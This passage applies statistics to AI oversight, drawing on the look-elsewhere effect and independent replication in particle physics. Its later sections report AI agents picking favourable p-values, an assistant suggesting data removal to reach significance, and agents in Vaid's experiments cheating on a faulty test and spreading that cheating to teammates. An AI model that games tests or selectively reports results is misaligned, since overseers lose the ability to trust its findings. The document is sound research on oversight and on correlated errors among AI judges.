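Adding the local p-value, 0.00000029, hardly changes this. The global p-value is about 78 times the local one, which reduces the significance from 5 sigma to 4.08 sigma. The chance of a false signal is about 1 in 45,000 instead of 1 in 3.5 million.

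A common rule of thumb is to divide the range by the width of the bump, which here gives a trial factor of 50. Grosso and colleagues show that this works at about 3 sigma but gives too low a value at 5 sigma, because the trial factor grows with the local significance. The trial factor also depends on the signal physicists are looking for. A search of the same data for wider bumps has fewer distinct places to look, and so a smaller trial factor.

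In the Higgs search, ATLAS found a local significance of 5.9 sigma, or a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. It had searched masses from 110 to 600 GeV, which gave a trial factor of about 100. Multiplying the local p-value by this factor gives a global p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 5.1 sigma. CMS found a local significance of 5.0 sigma, and its trial factor of about 12 for the range from 110 to 145 GeV reduces this to a global significance of about 4.5 sigma.

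*Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial factor of only about 26 for the ATLAS search, calculated at 3 sigma. Trial factors grow with significance, but this one would reach only about 50 at 5.9 sigma, so the choice of 3 sigma explains just part of the difference. Trial factors matter most for weak signals. A factor of 26 reduces a 3-sigma excess to an unremarkable 1.8 sigma.

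The correction assumes that the local p-values are right. When Araz and Spannowsky ran standard methods over a wide range of masses, they got false excesses of 10 sigma or more, because the classifier had distorted the background. A trial factor of 100 would reduce 10 sigma to only about 9.5 sigma. Physicists therefore have to calibrate the local p-values before they correct for the number of places searched.

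### How much counts as "elsewhere"

There is no single correct trial factor because people can reasonably disagree about what to count. As Grosso and colleagues put it, a graduate student might count the masses in one analysis. The leader of a group of searches might count all of them, the head of the collaboration might count everything it does, and the director of the laboratory might count every experiment there. A 3-sigma excess that excites the student may therefore not surprise the director.

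Even the range of a single search is debatable. Before the LHC, an earlier collider had excluded a Higgs boson lighter than 114.4 GeV with 95% confidence. Leaving out the excluded masses would reduce the trial factor. But physicists would still have wanted to claim a strong signal at 112 GeV, so Grosso and colleagues think it is better to count those masses.

A correction for the number of places searched can easily be incomplete. In 2021, a group combined several ATLAS and CMS searches and reported evidence for a new particle with a mass of about 151 GeV, at 5.1 sigma locally and 4.8 globally. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"*, noticed that the group had fitted a separate signal strength in each of six channels but calculated the significance as if there were only one. Fixing this reduced the result to 4.1 sigma locally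 and 3.5 globally. The remaining correction, from 4.1 to 3.5, covers only the search over masses between 140 and 155 GeV. The group might also have chosen other datasets or tests if the data had looked different, and Fowlie calls these further look-elsewhere effects "imponderable".

Physicists can correct for even a broad search if they define it in advance. CDF scanned 5,036 mass distributions in 399 kinds of event. To get the global p-value, its physicists repeatedly ran the entire search on simulated background and recorded the most significant bump each time. But nobody formally corrects for all the searches at a laboratory. The 5-sigma threshold is meant to leave enough margin for those searches and for errors nobody has thought of.

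### When the search happens inside a neural network

Physicists sometimes train a classifier on simulated signals and freeze it before they look at the real data. Such a classifier adds nothing to the look-elsewhere effect, so they only have to correct for the masses they scan. However, the label-free methods that CMS used in its search for anomalous jets learn from the real data. If physicists test a network on the same data it was trained on, the training is itself a search, because the network may have learned to recognise a chance cluster of events, which will then look like a signal.

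An ordinary bump search tests one mass at a time, and it can mistake a fluctuation for a signal only if the fluctuation has roughly the right shape. A flexible network can adapt to fluctuations of any shape, in any combination of the measured properties. Nobody can count how many possibilities the network has in effect tried, because the number depends on its architecture, its training and how finely it can distinguish events.

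The effect does not require a complicated network. *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (2025) starts with a method that picks the bin with the most surprising number of events. Testing the chosen bin on the data used to choose it gave wrong p-values, while testing it on independent data gave correct ones. The same thing happened with neural networks.

Gross and Vitells's shortcut does not work here, because the formula for the number of crossings assumes a particular statistical distribution that a trained network's output generally does not follow. Physicists can still run the whole search on background-only data, as GAME did, but they have to retrain the network on every simulated dataset. Reaching 5 sigma takes about 10 million retrainings, which at one hour each would take a single computer more than 1,100 years.

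Grosso and colleagues compare this with several cheaper remedies:

| Remedy | Are the p-values right? | Effect on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole search, including training, on background-only data | Yes, if the background model is right | None is lost |
| Restrict what the network can learn | Not by itself, but the error is smaller | The search misses signals too fine for the network to resolve |
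| Train on one part of the data and test on another | Yes | Lower, because only part of the data is used for the test |
| Divide the data into several parts and test each with a network trained on the others (k-folding) | Nearly, but a small bias remains | Probably less is lost than with a single split, but nobody has measured how much |

Physicists can restrict the network by, for example, limiting the size of its weights or building it from a few simple bump-shaped functions. A network with so few functions cannot respond to many separate fluctuations at once. But physicists who don't know what signal they are looking for also don't know how much detail the network can ignore without missing the signal.

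K-folding still gives slightly wrong p-values, even though physicists never test a network on the events it was trained on. The networks share most of their training data, so their results are not independent when physicists combine them. Simulations can correct most of this bias, but nobody has shown that the correction is reliable at high significance.

Splitting the data makes the test less sensitive. Suppose a signal would reach 5 sigma in the full dataset. Correcting for a trial factor of 78 leaves 4.1 sigma. If physicists instead use half of the data to choose a place and the other half to test it, they need no correction, but the half used for testing gives only 5/√2, or about 3.5 sigma. By this rough comparison, splitting is better only if the trial factor is above about 700. When a colleague suggested in 1968 that experimenters publish each dataset as two independent experiments,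 Rosenfeld similarly decided that splitting the data "does no good". He was probably right about the bump searches of his time, but a flexible network may have a much larger trial factor.

Trying several networks on the same data and reporting the best result adds another search. For instance, the 2.9 sigma in CMS's five-method search is only a local significance. Physicists can correct for the additional search by running all the methods on the same simulated datasets, which also accounts for the overlap between the methods.

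### Repeated looks at growing data

The number of times researchers check their data matters as well as the number of places they search. A researcher who keeps adding data and checking the p-value will eventually see it fall below 5%, even if there is no effect. The problem is small at 5 sigma, because the largest significance reached by chance grows extremely slowly with the number of checks, and because physicists usually analyse a few large datasets instead of checking every day. It is more serious at lower thresholds.

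One solution is to use e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. More generally, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A researcher can therefore check the e-value after every new result and stop at any time.

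Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an AI model is better than chance at yes-or-no predictions. The overseer bets that it is right 60% of the time. Each correct prediction then multiplies the e-value by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the model is guessing, these average to 1. After 65 correct predictions and 35 wrong ones, the e-value is

1.2⁶⁵ × 0.8³⁵ ≈ 57,

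which is enough to reject guessing at the 5% level, even if the overseer checked after every prediction.

E-values still need a correction when a researcher searches in many places. The largest of several e-values is not itself an e-value, but their average is, even if the tests are related to each other. If one of 50 places has an e-value of 10,000, the average is at least 10,000 divided by 50, or 200. The researcher can give some places more weight than others in the average, but has to choose the weights before seeing the data.

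Grosso and colleagues don't recommend e-values for an ordinary search of a fixed dataset, where they are usually less likely to detect a real signal than well-calibrated p-values. They also note that a powerful e-value requires a specific alternative hypothesis, such as the 60% in this example, and a search for anything unusual doesn't have one.

### Screening first and confirming later

Physicists can tolerate some mistakes when choosing which anomalies to examine more closely, but not when announcing a new particle. The false discovery rate, which is the average share of selections that are false, suits the first situation. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false selection, suits the second.

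The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests and a 5% limit, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.001. The correction works even if the tests are related, but it is then stricter than necessary.

The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Physicists sort the N p-values from smallest to largest and find the last rank k at which the p-value is at most kα/N. They then select everything up to that rank.

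Grosso and colleagues compare the two in a simulated search of 50 kinds of event, ten of which contain a signal. In one simulated dataset, Bonferroni selected five of the ten. Benjamini–Hochberg also selected a sixth, which had a p-value of 0.0035 and a limit of 6 × 0.05/50 = 0.006. It narrowly missed a seventh, with a p-value of 0.0079 and a limit of 0.007. These are the averages over 3,000 simulated datasets:

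| Procedure | Chance of at least one false selection | Average share of selections that are false | Signals found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the 50 kinds of event | 85% | 20% | 7.0 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 22% | 4% | 4.9 |
| Bonferroni | 4% | 1% | 3.4 |

Benjamini–Hochberg finds over 40% more signals than Bonferroni, but it produces at least one false positive in more than a fifth of the searches. That trade-off is worthwhile if a false positive only wastes some follow-up work, but not if it leads to a false announcement.

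Grosso and colleagues therefore propose treating screening and discovery separately. A search for unspecified anomalies would flag anything above 3 sigma globally, which background alone would reach in about 1 of 740 searches. Physicists would then use the flagged anomaly to define a specific signal and look for it in fresh data, claiming a discovery only at 5 sigma globally. For a process that current theory predicts, such as the production of two Higgs bosons at once, 3.5 sigma would be enough.

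The proposal would make label-free networks much easier to use, because physicists would need calibration by repeated retraining only at the screening stage. They can measure a probability of 1 in 740 with several thousand retrainings instead of 10 million. But the proposal would also make discoveries harder to claim, since many physicists now apply the 5-sigma threshold to the local significance. Under the new rule, CMS's 5.0 sigma for the Higgs boson would not have been enough by itself. Grosso and colleagues offer these thresholds as a starting point for discussion. They also point out that screening is of little use if physicists can't tell where an anomaly came from, because they would then waste their follow-up work on errors in the background model.

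### AI systems that try many things and report the best

An AI system can produce far more hypotheses, analyses and attempted solutions than a person can, which makes the look-elsewhere effect more important. If a system tests 10,000 false hypotheses and reports every result with a p-value below 0.001, it will report about 10 false positives. Each may come with a correct calculation and a convincing explanation, and an overseer who sees only one of them cannot know about the other 9,999 tests.

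Now suppose the overseer has each reported result retested on independent data with the same threshold. Each false find has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, so on average 0.01 remain. If ten other hypotheses are true and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a true one, about eight of them pass the first round and about six pass both.

The overseer could instead use a stricter threshold from the start. To keep the chance of any false find at 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/10,000, or about 4.4 sigma. All 10,000 tests would then need nearly twice as much data to keep the same chance of detecting a true effect, whereas the second round repeats fewer than 20 of them.

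### When attempts can be counted

An overseer can count attempts if the system has to make them through software the overseer controls, such as a server that runs every test and keeps a log. If the system writes 100 answers and submits the one with the highest confidence, the overseer knows it made 100 attempts. But the answers will often be similar, so correcting for 100 independent attempts would be too strict.

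It is better to calibrate the whole procedure, following the principle behind GAME. The overseer can have the model write 100 answers to each of many solved problems and keep the one with the highest confidence each time. The wrong answers among those kept show how high the confidence in a wrong answer tends to be after this selection. Zhang and colleagues describe the look-elsewhere effect in similar terms, as a mismatch between the procedure behind the null distribution and the one that produced the result. If the two procedures are the same, no further correction is necessary, though the solved and unsolved problems still have to be exchangeable.

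The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can help an overseer judge many answers because, unlike a plain p-value threshold, it limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accepted answers that are wrong. Araz and Spannowsky simulated 200 regions, ten of which contained a signal. If all 200 had contained only background, a plain 5% threshold would have let through about ten false candidates. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the procedure accepted all ten signal regions and two background regions in the run they show. Over many runs, the average share of false candidates among those accepted stayed below 10%.

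They point out that the procedure still works when all the p-values come from the same calibration set, as they usually would for an overseer. But the set must be large. To accept one of 200 answers under a 5% Bonferroni limit, the overseer would need about 4,000 solved cases.

Other attempts leave no record. An agent can look at a chart, consider five analyses in its reasoning and run only the most promising one. A person can run the agent 20 times and show the overseer the best report. Training is also a kind of search, as it is for the label-free networks, because it favours whatever scored well on the training problems.

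Fresh data help in these cases because the overseer does not need to know how the system arrived at its claim. Once the claim and the test are fixed, data that played no part in choosing them give a valid p-value, whether the system tried one idea or a million. The system must not have seen the new data, and the check works properly only once. If the system learns the result, changes its method and tries again on the same data, each new attempt is another place searched, as in the weak-to-strong experiment.

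Some claims have no fresh data. If a system writes a mathematical proof, nobody can collect a new sample to test it on. With a reliable proof-checking program this doesn't matter, and the system can make a million attempts, because the program accepts only valid proofs. A fallible judge is different. If the judge accepts each wrong proof with a probability of 1%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 wrong proofs is

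1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Asking the same judge again may not help, so the overseer needs a judge with different weaknesses. The calculation also assumes that wrong proofs are accepted by chance. A system that has learned what the judge overlooks may need only one attempt to get a wrong proof accepted, and correcting for the number of attempts would not detect the error.

### Do AI agents pick favourable results?

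Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four AI coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked each for "one compelling, defensible finding". A sound analysis fixed in advance would give a p-value of 0.05 or less in about 5% of runs. The agents reported such a p-value in 54% to 98% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. Someone who ran independent tests and reported only the lowest p-value would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and 76 to reach 98%.

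The request invited this behaviour, so these rates don't show what agents do when someone gives them a precise question and a fixed method. But many people do ask for something interesting. The agents also tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they chose the tests after looking at the data. An agent might look at 50 outcomes, notice that five seem promising, test those five and correct for five tests rather than 50.

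*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) adds evidence from real use. It describes an AI assistant for people who compare two versions of a product. In several sessions, the assistant recommended ways to get a significant result, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users had asked for this almost openly, for example by asking whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. The team now audits completed sessions for such requests. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so it shows only that agents sometimes go along with what a user wants.

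*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found less cause for concern. Researchers ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times on a question about immigration and social policy that many human teams had already analysed. When the prompt described a researcher with anti-immigration views, the agents chose different methods, but their average estimates and final verdicts did not change, whereas human analysts with such views had shifted their estimates. This does not contradict the other results, because the question was fixed and nobody asked for a striking finding. The average over many runs can also stay the same while individual runs vary a lot, so a user who sees only one run, or picks one, may get an estimate far from the average.

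Gunsilius and colleagues also have a way to correct a reported p-value without knowing what the agent tried. It works by restarting the agent:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports an analysis with a p-value.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples and run the agent's code on each. They sort the subsamples by whether this analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the reported one.
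3. They restart the agent on subsamples of both kinds, with the original prompt, and record how often it chooses the same analysis again.

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, its choice did not depend on the result, and the p-value stands. If it prefers the analysis when the result looks good, the p-value has to rise. Let p be the reported p-value, a the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chooses the analysis again, and b the share of the others. The corrected p-value is

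p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

The corrected p-value is the share of the times the agent chooses this analysis that would give a p-value as small as the reported one if there were no effect. For example, suppose the reported p-value is 0.03 and the agent chooses the analysis again on 60% of the favourable subsamples but only 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is then (0.03 × 0.6)/(0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.2), or about 0.085, which most researchers would not call significant.

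In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%. On real data, the agents differed. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An overseer therefore cannot rely on an agent's account of how carefully it searched.

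The method can be slow, because restarting an agent took up to 157,000 times as long as running the code it had written. It also assumes that the prompt was fixed before anyone saw the data, so it does not correct for a person who keeps rewording the prompt until they like the answer. And it works only if the agent's choices on small samples predict its choices on the full data well.

The most demanding assumption for oversight is what Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". It requires the agent to describe its analysis truthfully, write code that matches the description, and judge correctly whether two analyses are the same. An overseer could have a different model compare the analyses and could check the code separately. But if the agent might be trying to deceive, it is safer for the overseer to run a test on data the agent has never seen.

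## Rival experiments and independent errors

Fresh data can expose a result that came from searching in too many places. But a faulty detector will usually still have its fault when it records the fresh data. Physicists build a second detector to catch that kind of error.

### What separates ATLAS and CMS, and what they share

ATLAS and CMS stand on opposite sides of the LHC ring and record different collisions. They also use different technology. For example, CMS measures electrons and photons with lead tungstate crystals, while ATLAS uses layers of lead in liquid argon. Each collaboration has its own physicists and writes its own reconstruction software. Junk and Lyons explain that colliders usually have several detectors that are not exact copies, so that physicists can replicate results without depending on a single technology.

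The two collaborations normally keep their results from each other until they are ready to release them. They don't share a statistics committee, because physicists suspect that a rival might recommend larger uncertainties to make the other side's result look weaker. The rivalry gives each side a reason to look for the other's mistakes, and to find its own first. It also rewards speed. *Challenges for early discovery in ATLAS and CMS* (2007), written before the LHC started, predicted strong pressure for early results and warned against compromising on quality.

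*ILC Reference Design Report Volume 4* (2007), part of a proposal for a future collider, argues that one detector is not enough, even if two teams analyse its data. That arrangement would be cheaper than building two detectors, but according to the report, parallel analyses inside one collaboration have often failed to settle important results. The report was making the case for two detectors, so it is not a neutral source, but what happened at OPERA supports its argument.

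ATLAS and CMS still have a lot in common, and any of it could make both experiments wrong in the same way. The same accelerator supplies their beams. They use many of the same event generators (programs that simulate what comes out of a collision), and both use Geant4 to simulate how particles pass through a detector. They rely on the same theory and on similar models of how the quarks and gluons inside a proton share its momentum. *Was the Higgs boson discovered?* (2015) adds that the two detectors work on the same principle and have similar overall structures.

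### When the second experiment agrees

In July 2012, ATLAS measured the mass of the new particle as 126.0 GeV and CMS as 125.3 GeV, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6 GeV. Both saw it in their two most sensitive channels, pairs of photons and sets of four electrons or muons (*Twenty Years of Searching for the Higgs Boson*, 2014). A shared fault could not easily have caused this agreement. For example, each collaboration estimated the background in the photon channel by fitting a smooth curve to its own data, so a mistake in an event generator would not have created a bump at the same mass in both.

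The agreement also removed most of the look-elsewhere effect. Once one experiment has reported a mass, physicists at the other need to look only at that mass, so their local significance needs little correction.

Two experiments can also agree by chance. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported too many pairs of photons with a combined mass of about 750 GeV. In ATLAS's published analysis the excess was 3.9 sigma locally and 2.1 globally. CMS first reported 2.6 sigma locally. Taking ATLAS's global p-value (0.018) and CMS's local one (0.0047), since ATLAS had already picked out the mass, their product is x = 0.000084. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine two independent p-values, then gives

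p = x(1 − ln x) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 1 in 1,150. It is easy to see why theorists wrote some 500 papers about the excess. But ATLAS and CMS search in a great many places, so a coincidence this good was likely to turn up sooner or later. By August 2016 they had several times as much data, and the excess had gone. CMS's data had made a chance excess at ATLAS look more convincing, and only more collisions could show that it was chance.

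The pentaquark is a worse case, because far more experiments agreed. In 2003, four experiments reported signs of a particle made of four quarks and an antiquark, with a mass of about 1.54 GeV and significances of 4 to 5 sigma. Six more reported evidence for it over the next couple of years. Later studies with many more events found nothing, including one in which a group repeated its own original measurement. Junk and Lyons list several possible reasons for the false results, including poor background estimates, bad luck, and physicists choosing their events and the mass of the peak without blinding. The physicists on the six follow-up experiments that reported evidence knew where the first four had seen a peak. If that influenced their choices, their results were not independent confirmations, even though they came from separate experiments.

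### When the second experiment disagrees

In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos from CERN had reached its detector at Gran Sasso in Italy, about 730 km away, some 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The significance was about 6 sigma. The physicists had blinded the analysis by using out-of-date timing corrections from 2006, which put their first answer off by about a microsecond, and switching to the right ones only at the end. But blinding could not reveal a fault in the timing system.

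OPERA then repeated the measurement with very short pulses of protons, so that the physicists could time each neutrino individually. Twenty neutrinos arrived an average of about 62 nanoseconds early, which seemed to confirm the anomaly. The repeat ruled out a mistake in how the physicists had compared the long pulses with the neutrinos' arrival times. But the time signal still reached the detector through the same optical fibre, and a bad connection was delaying it by about 73 nanoseconds. A second fault, in the detector's clock, partly offset this error.

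Physicists from LVD, another detector in the same laboratory, helped to measure the timing error. Cosmic-ray muons sometimes pass through both LVD and OPERA, and a comparison of their arrival times showed that OPERA's clock had been off by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 to 2011. A third detector, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos from the same beam and found no difference from the speed of light, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, give the corrected value from the original data as 6.5 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of about 11. OPERA ran again with a special beam in May 2012, and its follow-up paper with the same title (2012) reports 0.6 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 3. Other experiments at Gran Sasso got similar results, according to *Some Considerations on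 Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013).

LVD and ICARUS shared a laboratory with OPERA, and ICARUS also shared its beam, but they could expose the error because neither used OPERA's faulty connection. OPERA's own repeat could not expose it because it changed the beam but still used that connection.

An earlier American experiment, MINOS, had measured neutrinos travelling faster than light by 5.1 ± 2.9 parts in 100,000. OPERA's original result, about 2.5 parts in 100,000, falls within that range, so anyone who simply counted experiments could have claimed that MINOS supported it. But the MINOS uncertainty was so large that its result was also only 1.8 sigma from the speed of light.

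A disagreement does not always lead physicists to the mistake. In 2022, CDF reported that the W boson had a mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, about 7 sigma above the theoretical prediction of roughly 80,357 MeV. In 2024, CMS reported 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, in line with the prediction. If the two experiments' errors are independent, the uncertainty on the difference is

√(9.4² + 9.9²) ≈ 13.7 MeV,

which makes the difference of 73.3 MeV a conflict of 5.4 sigma. Shared errors would make it worse, because an error that moves both values in the same direction cancels out of the difference. With a correlation of 0.3, the conflict would be 6.4 sigma.

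ATLAS and LHCb, another LHC experiment, also found masses close to the prediction. That makes a mistake at CDF the most likely explanation, but nobody has found one. The three LHC results are also not fully independent of each other, because they all depend on similar models of the proton.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two checkers each miss a proportion p of the mistakes put in front of them. If their misses are independent, both miss a given mistake with probability p². Now let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same mistakes. By definition,

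ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

and rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 0.80% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If each checker misses 10% of mistakes (p = 10%), an independent second checker would catch 90% of the mistakes the first one misses. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the second would catch only 45%. Correlation increases joint failures by a larger factor when the checkers are better. At ρ = 0.5, joint failures are 5.5 times as common as under independence if each checker misses 10%, and about 50 times as common if each misses 1%.

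More checkers help less than one might hope. If n checkers all have the same correlation with each other, their average has the same variance as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent checkers. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand checkers provide about as much independent information as two. (The formula describes averages, so it does not directly predict how accurate a majority vote will be.)

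### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since examiners write wrong answers to be tempting. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

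Later experiments measured the correlation directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used forecasts of 568 events.

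| Experiment | Models | Average correlation | Number of independent checkers they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 out of 10 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 out of 9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 out of 3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Small models | 0.59 | 1.7 out of 30 |
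| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 out of 3 |

In Kohli's main dataset, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine unanimous judges of the same quality whose errors were independent. The full panel scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%.

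The three frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were each right about 92% of the time. With p = 8% and ρ = 0.56, the formula gives an expected rate of 4.8% for two of them being wrong on the same question, 7.4 times the rate for independent errors. Hossain and colleagues measured 7.7 times. Adjusting for question difficulty, which they suspected might explain this, hardly changed the correlation on this dataset.

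These correlations may have sources other than similar thinking. Forecasters also share an error whenever an event surprises everyone, which explains part of the 0.77. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

A faulty answer key can also make judges' errors look correlated. Suppose two judges err independently on 5% of two-option questions, and the key is wrong on 3%. Both judges will usually answer those 3% correctly and be marked wrong, which produces an apparent correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so the corrupted labels accounted for a smaller share of their apparent errors than they would for a frontier model. For the same reason, someone who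 scores superhuman systems against human experts' answers could mistake a shared insight for a shared error.

### Does it help to mix developers?

An overseer who uses models from different companies may still get shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models and simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of this shared error, and the rest depends on how accurate each model is.

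*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors with the model it was checking than one from the same family. Pairing a model that tended not to commit to an answer with a more decisive one did help, though the experiment covered only six combinations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of models chosen for their diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than other groups, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

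Mixing levels of ability does more. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, and those of three Gemini models 0.40. Between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one, it was only 0.07. Consider a frontier judge that is wrong 8% of the time and an open-weight judge that is wrong 34% of the time. By Gorbett and colleagues' version of the formula, which allows different error rates,

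P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) ≈ 3.6%.

That is lower than the 4.8% for two frontier judges, even though one judge in the mixed pair is much worse. But the mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of questions, compared with 6% for the frontier pair, and someone has to settle every disagreement.

Majority votes discard much of this information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Where people can investigate further, it is better to investigate a disagreement than to let the majority decide.

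Combining models can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also explains why the fact that models come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent. Companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. If the specification is wrong, every model that checks the program against it will approve the wrong program.

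### Judges that favour similar models

Correlated errors can distort evaluation as well as weaken it. If a judge and the model it grades share a wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot recognise a right answer that contradicts its own, and this makes such judges poorly suited to overseeing stronger systems.

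Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how much two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. A simple measure of similarity is

(observed matches − chance matches) / (1 − chance matches).

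If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, graded with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results and with the high correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among their frontier judges.

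### Agents that see each other's work

In all these experiments, the models answered separately. When AI agents can see each other's work, their errors can become dependent even if they started out independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

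Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The rates may not apply to other work, because every problem was a programming task with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But the results do show that an overseer cannot predict how a team of agents will behave from how each agent behaves alone.

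An overseer could copy ATLAS and CMS and keep the agents' work separate, but this would also keep honest agents from influencing the others for the better. In Vaid's networks, 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings about the test. Physicists get some of the benefits of both separation and influence by working separately until they have a result and then criticising each other's work. Agents could do the same if each had to submit its work before seeing anyone else's.

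### Correlated evidence in a safety assessment

Shared errors are most dangerous when people combine many pieces of evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do the research to show that the next generation of AI is safe. Someone then has to combine the results into an overall estimate of the risk. The paper argues that this estimate could be far too confident even if no agent tries to deceive anyone and every result is correct within its scope, because the results may rest on the same assumptions.

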